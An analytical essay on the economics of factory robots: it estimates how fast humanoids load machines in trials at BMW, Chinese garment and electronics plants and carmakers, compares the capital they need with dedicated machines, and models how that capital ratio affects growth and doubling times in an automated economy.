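At some welding stations in car factories, a person still puts the stamped parts in position before the welding robots can start. People also feed sewing machines, drills and test boxes by hand. A robot that takes over one of these jobs only has to keep up with the person it replaces, not with a dedicated machine. But if it is slower, the machine it loads has to wait, and that machine costs just as much while it is idle.

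### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In 2025 Figure tested its previous humanoid, the Figure 02, in the body shop of BMW's Spartanburg plant. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, a frame that holds them in position while ordinary robot arms weld them. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 loaded parts. The parts went into over 30,000 cars, three per car.

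Each cycle was supposed to take 84 seconds, including 37 seconds for loading after the welding station's door opened. The robot had to place all three parts correctly, with a tolerance of 5 millimeters, in more than 99% of cycles. It was also meant to run each shift without needing anyone to pause or reset it. Figure didn't publish data on how well the robots met these targets, according to Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025).

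The robot loaded 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, which works out to roughly 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. That is 56% of the required rate. The robot may not be responsible for the whole shortfall. According to Automotive Logistics, the hall that assembles the X3 produces about 650 cars a day. Over two ten-hour shifts, that would be one car every 111 seconds, so a person at the same station would also have spent time waiting. Measured against that pace, the robot did 74% of the work a person would have done.

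The number of robots that did this work is less clear. According to Fortune (2025), a BMW spokesperson said that a Figure robot only practiced outside production hours until March 2025, and that a single robot then moved to live production. Assembly Magazine reports two robots over the whole pilot. If the two took turns, each did only half as much as these figures suggest.

BMW was satisfied enough to continue. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* describes the next project, in which the newer Figure 03 sorts parts from large containers into trolleys in the order the assembly line needs them.

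### The cost of a waiting machine

Suppose a $1 million machine works only as fast as its loader supplies it, and a person working at full speed keeps it completely busy. The factory replaces the person with a $100,000 robot that works at 30% of human speed. Output falls to 30% of its previous level, while the cost of the equipment rises to $1.1 million. Capital per unit of output is therefore 1.1 / 0.3, or about 3.7, times what it was.

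The robot's price is realistic. The Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker UBTech earned $118 million from 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, or about $109,000 each.

More generally, let n be the number of robots, s the speed of each relative to a person, and r the price of each relative to the machine. As long as the robots together are no faster than a person, the capital per unit relative to a machine with a human loader is

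(1 + n × r) / (n × s) = 1 / (n × s) + r / s

The first term is the cost of the underused machine and the second is the cost of the robots. With one robot they come to 3.33 and 0.33, so nearly all the extra capital is in the underused machine. Halving the robot's price would lower the total only from 3.7 to 3.5, but doubling its speed would lower it to 1.8.

Adding robots also helps, because they get more output from the same machine.

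| Robots | Output | Total equipment | Capital per unit, relative to a human loader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $1.1 million | 3.67 |
| 2 | 60% | $1.2 million | 2.00 |
| 3 | 90% | $1.3 million | 1.44 |
| 4 | 100% | $1.4 million | 1.40 |

Four robots restore full output at about 1.4 times the capital. The fourth robot is idle most of the time, so a factory with three such machines could share ten robots and lower the figure to 1.33.

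Slow robots are much better used to load and unload dedicated machines than to do the machines' work. At high volume, forming car panels with robot arms took 27 times as much capital as stamping them.

### When more robots don't fit

Four robots are only useful if they can work at the same time. Extra robots could fetch parts for BMW's welding station, but they would get in each other's way at its door. Welding also can't begin until all three parts are on the fixture.

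If a person needs the full 37 seconds to load the fixture, a robot at 30% of that speed needs 123 seconds. The other 47 seconds of the cycle stay the same, so the cycle grows from 84 seconds to 170 and output falls to 49%. With the prices in the example, capital per unit would be 2.2 times as high. This assumes that the robot can fetch the next three parts while the arms are welding, but a robot this slow might not be able to.

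A better solution is to let the loader work while the machine is running. With a two-fixture turntable, the loader can fill one fixture while the machine works on the other. Volvo Trucks' *Volvo P6700 17jph Bodyside Sub Assemblies 07*, a planning sheet for a welding cell with a turntable, shows a person working for 59.6 seconds of a 212-second cycle and waiting for the rest. A robot working at 30% of that person's speed would need 199 seconds, so the cell would lose no output. However, unlike the robot, the person would have time to load a second cell.

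Slow loading also matters less when the machine is slow. If a lathe cuts for ten minutes and a person changes the part in 30 seconds, a robot working at 30% of the person's speed takes 100 seconds, and the lathe still makes 90% as many parts as it would with the person.

A slow robot does the most damage on a continuous assembly line, where one late station can hold up all the others and idle equipment that can cost far more than $1 million. A robot there has to match the line's pace from its first day or work on a side branch, with a stock of finished parts as a buffer.

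### Sewing machines in Chinese garment factories

Aitu, a Chinese company that makes automatic sewing equipment, is testing robots that feed fabric to machines. At a trade fair in Hangzhou in May 2026, a prototype took pieces of cloth from a stack, aligned them on a table and put them in a template machine, which sews along a programmed path. The machine then sewed two collar pieces by itself.

The robot took ten seconds just to bring a piece of cloth to the table, according to 潮新闻. Aitu's chief executive told the outlet that the robot works at 20% to 30% of a worker's efficiency, can only do simple loading and unloading, and needs different hands for different jobs. China Daily (2026) reports that a robot from one of Aitu's partners, the Zhejiang Innovation Center for Humanoid Robotics, takes less than ten seconds per operation and aligns layers of fabric to within 2 millimeters.

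Xinhua reports that for one kind of product and fabric, Aitu's robots separated the pieces successfully 97% of the time, and more than 98% of the resulting sewing met quality standards. So about 95% of attempts ended in good work. A different fabric could easily lower that rate, since Aitu says robots struggle with materials they haven't handled before.

Aitu estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months, which is hard to reconcile with the robot's speed. Leitech (2026) gives labor savings for electronics factories that imply about 70,000 yuan a year per worker. At that wage, a robot that does a quarter of one person's work saves about 26,000 yuan, or $3,800, in 18 months. Running it for three shifts a day would raise the savings to $11,300. For the estimate to hold, the robot would have to be very cheap or much faster, or wages would have to be higher. In Leitech's example,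 even a humanoid that replaces two workers loses money, because it saves 140,000 yuan a year but costs 180,000 in depreciation and maintenance.

Parallel robots also help less with a cheap machine than with the $1 million machine, because leaving a cheap machine idle wastes little capital. If a sewing machine cost $10,000 and each robot cost $30,000 and worked at 25% of human speed, one robot would raise capital per unit 16-fold. Four would still raise it 13-fold, and their price would matter most because they would account for $120,000 of the $130,000 total.

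### Robots that match or beat a person

On a seat-belt line run by PIA Automation in Ningbo, a G2 robot did better than the worker it replaced. According to China Daily's *Ningbo robots ready to join production line* (2025), the robot places aluminum parts on a tapping machine, which cuts screw threads inside holes, although Xinhua describes the tapping as the robot's own job.

According to Xinhua, the worker took about 18 seconds per cycle and the robot took as little as 12.9, which gives 18 / 12.9 = 1.4 times the output. China Daily reports 12 seconds for the robot. Both robot times are best times, and its average may be slower. Still, small rigid parts of a single type are much easier to handle than cloth. In the $1 million example, a robot at 1.4 times human speed would cut capital per unit by about a fifth, provided the machine could keep up.

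AgiBot's G2 robots at the Longcheer tablet factory reach 80% to 90% of human efficiency, the company told Leitech. *China's AgiBot Ships 15,000th Humanoid Robot as Factory Livestream Test Concludes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that during a six-day run in June they worked from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m., not around the clock as earlier coverage suggested. AGIBOT (2026) reports that they completed 64,828 tasks in just over 64 hours. If all eight robots worked the whole time, each completed a task every 28 seconds on average. Since an operation usually takes them 18 to 20 seconds, they would have spent about a third of the time waiting or stopped.

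Results at carmakers range from less than half of human productivity to the full pace of the line. UBTech, which works with the carmaker BYD, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026).

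Xiaomi's robots kept up with its car plant's 76-second cycle but made too many mistakes. In a three-hour test, two of them took nuts from an automatic feeder and put them in a fixture, where the station tightened them. They succeeded 90.2% of the time (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Four months later the success rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers (TechNode, *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory*, 2026). The robots succeeded 90% of the time at two newer tasks, sorting flexible console panels and folding parts bins. If one person would normally load both sides of the station, each robot replaces only half a worker, even at full pace.

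At a joint venture between SAIC and General Motors, a robot that AgiBot helped develop loads battery cells for an electric Buick. ChinaEVHome's *SAIC Deploys First Humanoid Robot on Buick Battery Production Line* (2026) reports that it keeps pace with the line and has a two-second cycle, though the two seconds probably cover a single movement. A robot that loads one machine all day has little need for legs. Gasgoo's *SAIC-GM's Xu Xiaoshun* (2026) reports that Xu, an engineer at the venture, prefers wheels for a robot's first factory jobs, partly because a humanoid weighing over 100 pounds could fall over.

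### Nights and weekends

A slow robot can match a person's weekly output by working longer hours. Someone on a single shift works about 40 hours a week, while the machine the robot loads is available for 168. A robot that works 80% of those 168 hours at 30% of human speed does as much in a week as a person does in 40 hours.

The benefit depends on how long the factory already runs its machines. This table uses the same $1 million machine and $100,000 robots. Each robot works at 30% speed and is available 80% of the time. The calculation for four robots treats their breakdowns and recharging as independent.

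| Hours a week with human loaders | Capital per unit, one robot | Capital per unit, four robots |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 168 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

Four slow robots more than double the output per dollar of a machine that people use for only one shift, but reduce it for a machine that people already run day and night. Many expensive machines are closer to running day and night, because their owners have good reason to pay for extra shifts. BMW Group says its Spartanburg plant already runs two shifts. If each lasts ten hours, five days a week, running nonstop could add at most 68% to the plant's hours.

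A robot also can't load a machine at night if nobody refills its bins or takes away the finished parts. At Longcheer, the robots followed the factory's schedule. Night work will be easier to arrange once robots also run the stations before and after the machine.

### Charging, repairs and human rescue

Most humanoids run for only two to four hours per charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. One that runs for three hours and then recharges for 45 minutes is available 80% of the time, not counting breakdowns. Battery swaps or a power cable would avoid most of that downtime.

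Repairs are harder to estimate. Figure reports few hardware failures at BMW, with the forearm failing most often, but gives no repair times. At Longcheer, engineers fixed about 60 problems between the first installation and the end of the June run, including sensor misreadings that caused collisions. When 潮新闻's reporters visited a Zeekr car plant, the humanoids were back in the laboratory for adjustments.

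Failures also take up human time. Suppose each of Xiaomi's cycles saves a person 76 seconds of work, and each failure takes someone three minutes to clear up. At a success rate of 90.2%, clearing up failures uses 23% of the labor the robot saves. At 98% it uses 5%, and at the 99.99% that AgiBot reports for Longcheer, almost none. The percentages are the same for a slower robot, because it both fails less often and saves less work per hour.

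In one failure during the June run, a robot lost communication with the test equipment, two tablets ended up stacked together, and someone had to step in. The robot moved to another station and resumed about two minutes later. Longcheer's robotics manager, Li Long, told Zhang that a stoppage can be much more expensive where dozens of people or machines depend on the same line. Li says that matching human pace while staying very reliable is still "the key problem".

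The robots also take time to set up. AgiBot needed about four months for its first workstation at Longcheer but one to two weeks for later ones, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. If new factories can copy a working station, most of their machines won't need a months-long robot setup.

### How many workers one robot replaces

The number of full-time workers that a robot replaces is

workers replaced = speed relative to a person × hours a week × uptime / 40

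where uptime is the share of those hours in which the robot is available for work. The table compares a normal 40-hour week without stoppages to nonstop running with 80% uptime.

| Robot and task | Speed relative to a person | Workers replaced, 40-hour week | Workers replaced, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aitu, feeding fabric | 20–30% | 0.2–0.3 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Walker S2, selected tasks | 30–50% | 0.3–0.5 | 1.0–1.7 |
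| Figure 02, loading sheet metal | 56–74% | 0.6–0.7 | 1.9–2.5 |
| AgiBot G2, loading tablets | 80–90% | 0.8–0.9 | 2.7–3.0 |
| G2, feeding a tapping machine | 140% (best time) | 1.4 | 4.7 |

The last column is a projection, since none of these robots worked day and night in the trials described here. Even Figure's 200-hour parcel run needed three robots to fill one position. The numbers also leave out the people who maintain the robots and step in when they fail.

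The equipment cost of replacing a worker depends heavily on how many hours the robot runs. A $100,000 robot that works at 30% of a worker's speed costs $333,000 per worker replaced if it runs one shift, but only about $100,000 if it runs day and night.

A 2025 trial at a car-parts plant suggested that one AgiBot robot could replace up to two workers, according to Yicai Global's *AgiBot Robot Starts at Fulin Precision Plant*. At 85% of human speed, the robot would have to work 94 hours a week to do so, or roughly two shifts a day for six days. To replace four workers, as some growth estimates assume, a robot with 80% uptime would have to be 19% faster than a person, and only the G2's best time at the tapping machine is that fast. A robot that matched human speed would have to work 95% of all the hours in the week, which leaves about 70 minutes a day for charging, repairs and everything else.

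## What the five comparisons have in common and where they differ

A robot that loads a machine works with it instead of replacing it, so machine loading has no capital ratio. The table gives the results for the other four cases, at the speeds and prices used earlier. The parcel row is for a $100,000 humanoid, working alone or in a group of three that take turns charging. The can-filling row is for an ordinary robot arm, since robot bartenders were only a stand-in.

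| Operation | Speed ratio | Dedicated machine | One robot | Capital ratio | Break-even load | Price evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking parcels from a pile | 1.7 | $132,000 | $100,000 | 1.3–3.9 | 26–77% | Weak: estimates on both sides |
| Placing small components | 39 | $236,000–$432,000 | $90,000 | 8–15 | 7–12% | Fairly good: company purchases |
| Filling cans | 67–200 | $7.6 million | $132,000 | 1.2–3.5 | 29–86% | Mixed: known line cost, guessed share for the filler |
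| Stacking cases on slow lines | 1–2 | $120,000 | $130,000 | 1.1–2.2 | 46–92% | Weak: sellers' guides and an old price |
| Forming 300,000 copies of a car panel | 2,000 | $63 million plus dies | $1 million | 27 | 4% | Mixed: known line cost, guessed cell cost |
| Forming 100 copies of a car panel | 2,000 | $63 million plus dies | $1 million | 0.06 | above 100% | Mixed, as above |
| Making car underbodies | 20–100 | $15 million | $132,000 | 0.5–1.5 | 68% to above 100% | Weak: mostly assumed |

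For underbodies, the speed ratio is the number of welding robots that one casting machine replaces, and the capital ratio also includes the dies and presses that the welded version needs.

The capital ratio for small components may be anywhere from 8 to about 15, depending on the price of a placement module. The earlier budget assumed $88,000 per module, which gives a ratio of 8. North Asia Strategic Holdings' *Discloseable Transaction Acquisition of Machines* (2021) records the purchase of 80 Fuji modules with accessories for 536 million yen, or roughly $59,000 each, which would raise the ratio to about 15 if the accessories include feeders. However, the announcement doesn't name the model, and the buyer may have paid less than a factory would because it also trades in such machines. QYResearch puts the average price of a placement machine at about $86,000 in 2024, but that average covers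 machines of every size.

### How much of the speed gap price removes

Accounting for equipment price narrows the gap between robots and machines most where the speed gap is largest. It shrinks the gap by a factor of about 75 for car panels at high volume and 58 for can filling, but only 3 to 5 for small components. It hardly narrows the gap for parcels and slow stacking lines, because the robots cost about as much as the machine, or more if three humanoids share one place. The speed ratios range from about 1 to 2,000, and the capital ratios at high volume range from 0.5 to 27.

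There are too few figures to support a single typical ratio, and several depend on a guessed price. Four of the operations have capital ratios near 1 at the favorable end of their ranges, and robots clearly need less capital for short runs of car panels. The dedicated machine has a large advantage only for small components and long runs of panels.

The choice of cases probably makes dedicated machines look better than they are on average, because manufacturers don't build them for operations where they would do badly. But factories also buy dedicated machines to save wages, and those machines can require more capital than robots would.

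A postal sorter may be one example. According to the US Postal Service Office of Inspector General's 2023 audit, *The Single Induction Package Sorter Machine Deployment and Performance*, these sorters average 2,719 packages an hour. Each works best with five employees, two to load it and three to empty its bins. The audit values 21 little-used machines at $38.3 million, or about $1.8 million each.

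If five $100,000 humanoids replaced the employees, the sorter and its crew would cost $2.3 million, or $855 for each package sorted per hour. A humanoid that carried packages to their bins by hand would match that if it sorted 117 an hour, or one every 31 seconds. If humanoids cost $30,000, it would need to sort only one every 87 seconds. That seems achievable, although hand sorting would take more floor space and the robots would need time to charge. The Postal Service bought the sorter because it was cheaper than hiring more people to sort by hand, and cheap robots would weaken that reason.

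### What makes dedicated machines fast

Handling many units at once accounts for much of the speed, but the cost of doing so varies widely. Extra nozzles on a placement head cost little. On another Fuji machine, going from one nozzle to 12 raises output 4.7-fold, according to *AIMEX III Specifications*. A can filler gains less per dollar because it needs a valve for every can it holds, and fast canning lines cost about as much per can as slower ones.

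Putting whole production lines side by side saves even less. FreightWaves' *USPS installs speedy, next-gen package sorting machines* describes a postal sorter in Arizona that can handle 50,000 packages an hour. It is essentially a larger version of a 7,000-an-hour machine, with ten parallel lines. Duplication like this raises the speed ratio but barely affects the capital ratio, since a factory can duplicate robots too.

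Continuous motion, as in a rotary filler, is probably cheap because the screws and wheels that keep the bottles moving are simple, though the announced line costs don't list these parts separately.

Presenting parts in a known position costs almost nothing when the packaging already does it, as tape does for components. Universal Instruments' *Odd-Form Assembly Automation* explains that a loose electronic component can come to rest in up to six positions, five of them wrong for picking. Most manufacturers line up loose parts with a bowl feeder, which works by vibration. Bowl feeders are expensive and tooled for a particular part, so a robot that depends on one loses much of its flexibility. Where a good feeder or tape exists, a robot can usually use it as well as a dedicated machine can.

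Forming a whole surface in one stroke takes the most capital, and the press and dies cost little per panel only when a factory makes many copies of the same panel.

Eliminating a task can cost almost nothing if it only requires a change to the product, such as replacing a cable with a rigid connector, but changing the equipment costs more. *Barcode Scanning In-Motion*, a supplier's account of one parcel-scanning tunnel, describes ten scanners doing a job that once took perhaps two scanners and one or two people to turn the packages. The ten scanners still couldn't read a barcode that faced the belt. Large castings remove 1,600 welds from each car, but the casting machines cost about as much as the equipment they replace.

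### Replacing a machine, serving it, or neither

The capital ratio has meaning only when robots and a dedicated machine can both do the whole job. Sometimes no such machine exists, and robots compete with people instead. Sprovieri (2024) notes in *Cobots Automate Electronics Assembly* that workers still fit connectors, transformers and other odd-shaped components by hand on electronics lines around the world.

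Robots that serve a machine affect how much it produces. USPS Office of Inspector General (2017) reports that 33 of the Postal Service's larger sorters cost over $141 million, or about $4.3 million each. Employees feed each sorter at five stations, according to USPS Office of Inspector General (2020), so each station has to supply 900 packages an hour for the sorter to reach its target of 4,500. Five $100,000 humanoids, one at each station, would add only about 12% to the sorter's cost.

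Whether the robots could keep the sorter busy matters more. *1時間1200個、夜通し働く 中国のヒューマノイド、物流現場でベテラン作業員に迫った* (Chatani, 2026) reports that RobotEra's humanoids each handled 600 parcels an hour in the laboratory but only about 100 when they began work at a center in Shenzhen in November 2025. At that rate, five robots would have limited the sorter to 11% of its target and raised capital per package ninefold. By the end of May 2026, each robot was handling 1,200 an hour, more than each station needs.

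Some machines do work that no number of robot arms could do. Robots can do some jobs that need large forces or high heat, such as forming a hood or welding an underbody, by working on one small spot at a time. That method fails when the whole workpiece has to be hot or under pressure at once. A steel furnace has to keep tons of metal molten, and a forging press has to squeeze a thick block hard enough to deform it all the way through.

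The need for extreme precision is harder to avoid. Fuji rates its fastest placement head as accurate to 0.025 millimeters, but the machines that print circuits on advanced chips align their patterns thousands of times more precisely. Cheaper robots wouldn't remove the need for any of these machines, although robots could load, clean and help build them.

### If robots become cheaper and faster

The next table shows the capital ratios with installed costs of $30,000 and $20,000 per robot. These costs favor the robots, because installing an ordinary arm usually costs more than the arm itself. The dedicated machines cost the same as before. For car panels, the two arms in each forming cell get cheaper, but the rails, frame and tools don't.

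| Operation | Current estimate | $30,000 robots | $20,000 robots | $30,000 robots, machine at half load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking parcels | 1.3–3.9 | 0.4–1.2 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Placing small components | 8–15 | 2.7–4.9 | 1.8–3.3 | 1.4–2.5 |
| Filling cans | 1.2–3.5 | 0.3–0.8 | 0.2–0.5 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Stacking cases on slow lines | 1.1–2.2 | 0.3–0.5 | 0.2–0.3 | 0.1–0.3 |
| Forming 300,000 copies of a panel | 27 | 21 | 21 | 12 |
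| Making car underbodies | 0.5–1.5 | 0.4–0.8 | 0.4–0.7 | 0.3–0.6 |

If robots cost $20,000 each, they would need less capital than dedicated machines for four of the six operations. Placement machines would still have a modest advantage, and presses would have a large one. Even if an entire forming cell cost only $60,000, the ratio for panels would be 1.6.

Some of the low ratios are too favorable to robots. The specialized machine for picking parcels is a robot arm, so its price would probably fall as robots get cheaper. The can-filling row leaves out the valves, which the arms would also need. If valves make up half of the filler's cost, including them raises the ratio with $30,000 robots from 0.3–0.8 to 0.8–1.3. The arms that stack heavy cases or carry welding guns are much sturdier than a $20,000 humanoid and may never be that cheap.

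The cost of robots for sorting parcels may already have begun to fall sharply. In August 2026 the Shenzhen company X Square Robot set out to beat Figure's average of 1,248 packages an hour and sorted 1,816, according to 陈 (2026), in *大小形状全随机！机器人挑战1小时分拣1248件，最终干了1816件！*. 凤凰网's *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成* (2026), a user-submitted column, reports that the system had two arms with simple grippers and no legs. The company estimates that the system costs 30% as much as American rivals' systems. If so, it needs about a fifth as much capital per parcel. But the test lasted one hour, while Figure's lasted 200, and the company hasn't explained which American prices it used.

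Bringing the robots up to human speed would change the table very little. Parcel robots already work at that speed, since estimates of a skilled person's pace range from 900 to about 1,300 parcels an hour. The arm that places small components takes two seconds for each, which a person with tweezers would struggle to match. In panel forming, the limit is how fast a tool can cover the surface, so human speed isn't a useful benchmark.

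Reaching human speed matters far more for robots that serve machines than for robots that replace them. In the earlier example of a $1 million machine, one slow robot raised capital per unit 3.7-fold. Cutting the robot's price from $100,000 to $20,000 lowers that multiple only to 3.4, but raising its speed to a person's instead lowers it to 1.1. Developers should therefore try to make robots cheap if they will replace machines, but should first make them fast if they will load machines.

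### Machines at half load

Running a dedicated machine at half load usually halves the capital ratio. The ratio falls a little less for panels, because the number of panels, and so the die cost per panel, stays the same. It also falls less for underbodies, because the welded version's dies would be underused too. With $20,000 robots and a half-loaded machine, the ratio for small components would be 0.9 to 1.6, so even for these the two methods could need about the same capital.

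Half load is a realistic assumption for large machines. FreightWaves reports that the Arizona sorter can handle more than a million packages a day but was handling about 500,000, with more expected in the holiday season. The USPS Office of Inspector General's *Planning and Deployment of the Matrix Regional Sorter* (2024) found that similar sorters in Atlanta and Chicago fell short of their expected hourly rate, partly because mail doesn't arrive evenly. In spring 2023, 23% of the smaller sorters in the 2023 audit ran on seven or fewer days a month. Postal managers disputed this, arguing that they keep some machines for the peak season.

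Flexible machines can also sit idle, although the half-load ratios above assume that robots stay busy with other work. In 2022, the Postal Service used 46% of its automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that can move between jobs) less than once a day, according to FreightWaves' *Automation underperforming for US Postal Service, watchdog says*.

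## How capital per unit of output sets the doubling time

When robot arms replace dedicated machines, the effect on growth depends on how much more capital the arms need and on how much of the economy's capital the replaced machines make up. Putting small components on circuit boards takes about eight times as much capital with robot arms as with a placement machine. But placement machines are a small part of the economy's capital and the rest would stay the same, so using arms for this job would slow growth by less than a factor of eight.

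### Growth with a single good

The simplest growth model has one good that serves as both output and capital, such as an all-purpose machine that only makes copies of itself. For cans and car panels, k was the dollars of equipment needed to make one unit a year. If output is also measured in dollars, k is measured in years. When $1.25 of capital makes $1 of output a year, k is 1.25 years, the time the capital takes to produce its own value.

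A capital stock K makes K/k of output a year. Its owners reinvest a share s of that output, and a fraction d of the stock wears out. The stock therefore grows by sK/k − dK a year, and dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = s/k − d

The doubling time is ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 / g.

If the owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out, a k of 1.25 years gives a growth rate of 0.8 a year and a doubling time of 10 months. Because growth compounds continuously, the economy is 2.2 times as large after a year, not 1.8 times. The example is realistic for a fully automated economy, since *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates a growth rate of 0.79 a year from data on hundreds of US industries.

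The formula has no term for labor because robots are part of K. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would greatly raise growth even if people still did all the research.

If nothing wears out, the growth rate is proportional to the share of output that is reinvested. An economy that reinvests half its output grows at a rate of 0.4 a year and doubles in 21 months. After two years, it would have less than half the output of an economy that started with the same output and reinvested everything.

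Wear has a smaller effect when growth is fast. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Depreciation of Fixed Assets* puts the loss on American business equipment at $1.27 trillion in 2024, or about 14% of its value. With d at 0.14, the example economy grows at 0.66 a year instead of 0.8 and doubles in 13 months. This probably overstates the effect of wear, because buildings last much longer than equipment and some of the recorded loss is obsolescence.

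In the example economy, replacement would take less than a fifth of output. It takes up a much larger share of investment today. Private investors in the US spent $1.65 trillion on new equipment in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment in new equipment*, and about 77% of that only made up for the yearly loss.

### Replacing one kind of machine with robots

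Suppose one kind of machine makes up a share σ of all capital, and robots with a capital ratio of r take over its work. The robots cost σr where the machines cost σ, and the remaining capital, 1 − σ, stays the same. Total capital per unit of output rises by a factor of

1 + σ(r − 1)

If the economy reinvests everything and nothing wears out, the doubling time rises by the same factor as capital per unit of output. The table gives doubling times in months, starting from 10.4 months with no increase in capital per unit of output.

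| Share of capital replaced | r = 0.5 | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 20.7 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 12.5 | 19.8 | 113 |
| 30% | 8.8 | 16.6 | 38.5 | 319 |

When robots replace 10% of capital, a ratio of 10 lengthens the doubling time to about 20 months, and a ratio of 100 lengthens it to more than nine years. The share of capital replaced matters as much as the ratio, so a ratio of 100 on 1% of capital lengthens the doubling time about as much as a ratio of 10 on 10%.

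Even nine years is too optimistic, because that estimate leaves out wear. With a ratio of 100, robots would make up 92% of all capital, and a year's output would be worth only 7.3% of the capital stock. If a robot lasts 12 years, about 8% of the robots wear out each year. Replacing them would take more than the economy's entire output, so the economy would shrink.

A sensible planner would not accept a ratio of 100 if the dedicated machine were available. The highest ratio in the five comparisons was 27, for car panels at high volume. If panel presses made up 1% of capital, replacing them with robots would lengthen the doubling time from 10.4 to 13 months.

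US data give a rough upper limit for σ. Private businesses held $35.9 trillion of fixed assets other than housing at the end of 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*. Equipment accounted for $9.3 trillion, or 26%, and that figure includes trucks, aircraft and computers, which robot arms can't replace. If a third of the equipment were machines that robots could replace, σ would be about 9%.

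The share would probably be higher in an economy built for growth, which needs fewer shops and offices. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that construction and all other capital each make up roughly half of the capital in the fastest-growing economy. A third of the non-construction half would be 17% of all capital. At that share, a ratio of 3 gives a doubling time of 14 months, and a ratio of 10 gives 26 months.

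Robots are a tiny part of today's capital. *Robots and Firm Investment* (Benmelech and Zator, 2022) found that robots accounted for less than 0.30% of spending on equipment. Existing factories therefore provide little direct evidence of how an economy would perform if robots did a large share of the work.

The formula also assumes that robots fit into the same buildings as the machines they replace. Structures make up 59% of US business capital, or $21.2 trillion, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, so extra floor space can be expensive. Suppose the replaced machines make up 10% of capital and their buildings another 5%. If robots have a capital ratio of 3 and need five times the floor space, the buildings add as much capital as the robots do. Total capital rises by 40% instead of 20%, and the doubling time is 14.6 months instead of 12.5.

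Slow robots can also lengthen the doubling time when they load machines instead of replacing them. In this case, r in the formula is the 3.7-fold rise in capital per unit from the earlier loading example, and σ is the share of capital in machines that have to wait for their loaders. The doubling time would be 13 months if those machines were 10% of capital, and nearly 18 months if they were 26%, which is all equipment's share of capital in the US data. Robots might have to load far more machines than they could sensibly replace, so slow loading could hold back growth more than slow manufacturing.

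### The cost of waiting for a machine

A dollar invested in an economy growing at rate g becomes e^(gτ) dollars after τ years. If a machine ties up capital for τ years before it starts work, its real cost is therefore e^(gτ) times its price. A one-year wait multiplies the cost by 2.2 at a growth rate of 0.8 a year, and by 7.4 at a rate of 2 a year. In today's economy, an investor who could earn 5% elsewhere would lose only about 5% by waiting a year.

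A builder can usually spread spending over the construction period. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the effective delay is about half the construction time, because the last materials go in just before a factory opens. If a machine takes a year to build and its maker spends steadily throughout, the penalty at a growth rate of 0.8 is about 1.5, compared with 2.2 if the maker spends everything at the start.

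Robots can make up for a higher capital ratio if they start work sooner. Suppose a dedicated machine needs k of capital per unit and has a lead time of τ_m, while robots need r × k and have a lead time of τ_r. Including the cost of waiting, the machine's capital comes to k × e^(gτ_m) and the robots' to r × k × e^(gτ_r). The robots cost less when

r < e^(g(τ_m − τ_r))

The table shows the highest capital ratio at which robots still break even.

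| Extra wait for the machine | g = 0.4 | g = 0.8 | g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 years | 2.2 | 5.0 | 55 |

The highest capital ratio at which robots are still the better choice doubles with every extra doubling time that the dedicated machine takes to arrive. At a growth rate of 0.8 per year, arms that fill cans, with a ratio of 1.2, would be the better choice if the filling machine took three months longer to arrive. Arms that place small components, with a ratio of 8, would need a head start of 2.6 years, and arms that form car panels at high volume would need more than four years. Waiting a few months for a standard machine therefore wouldn't make arms the better choice for components or long runs of panels.

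Tooling can have its own lead time. At a growth rate of 0.8, dies that cost $1 million and tie up that full amount for a year before use effectively cost $2.2 million. This raises the crossover between robot cells and press lines from about 1,900 copies of a panel a year to about 4,100. At a growth rate of 2, the crossover rises to nearly 14,000.

A machine maker's quoted delivery time can be much longer than the time the buyer's capital is tied up. If an order waits 18 months in a queue before the maker buys any steel, the buyer can invest the money elsewhere until then. A buyer who knows what the factory will need can join the queue early. Robots are most useful when no one foresaw the need, because they can do the work until the machine arrives and then move to another job.

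### Why faster machines help less when lead times are long

If all capital takes τ years to start work, the capital that enters service today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the economy was smaller. Let a be the growth rate without any delay, so that a = s/k if nothing wears out. The capital stock then grows by a × K(t − τ) a year. Under steady growth, K was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ) at that earlier time, so

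g = a × e^(−gτ)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more expensive, which in turn slows growth. Solving the equation numerically gives these yearly growth rates:

| Lead time | a = 0.8 | a = 2 | a = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.41 | 3.41 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.13 | 2.40 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 0.60 | 1.03 |

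This equation comes close to the results of a much more detailed model. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a three-month lag on all capital cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.66 a year, and a six-month lag cuts it to 0.58. The one-good equation gives 0.67 and 0.59 for the same lags.

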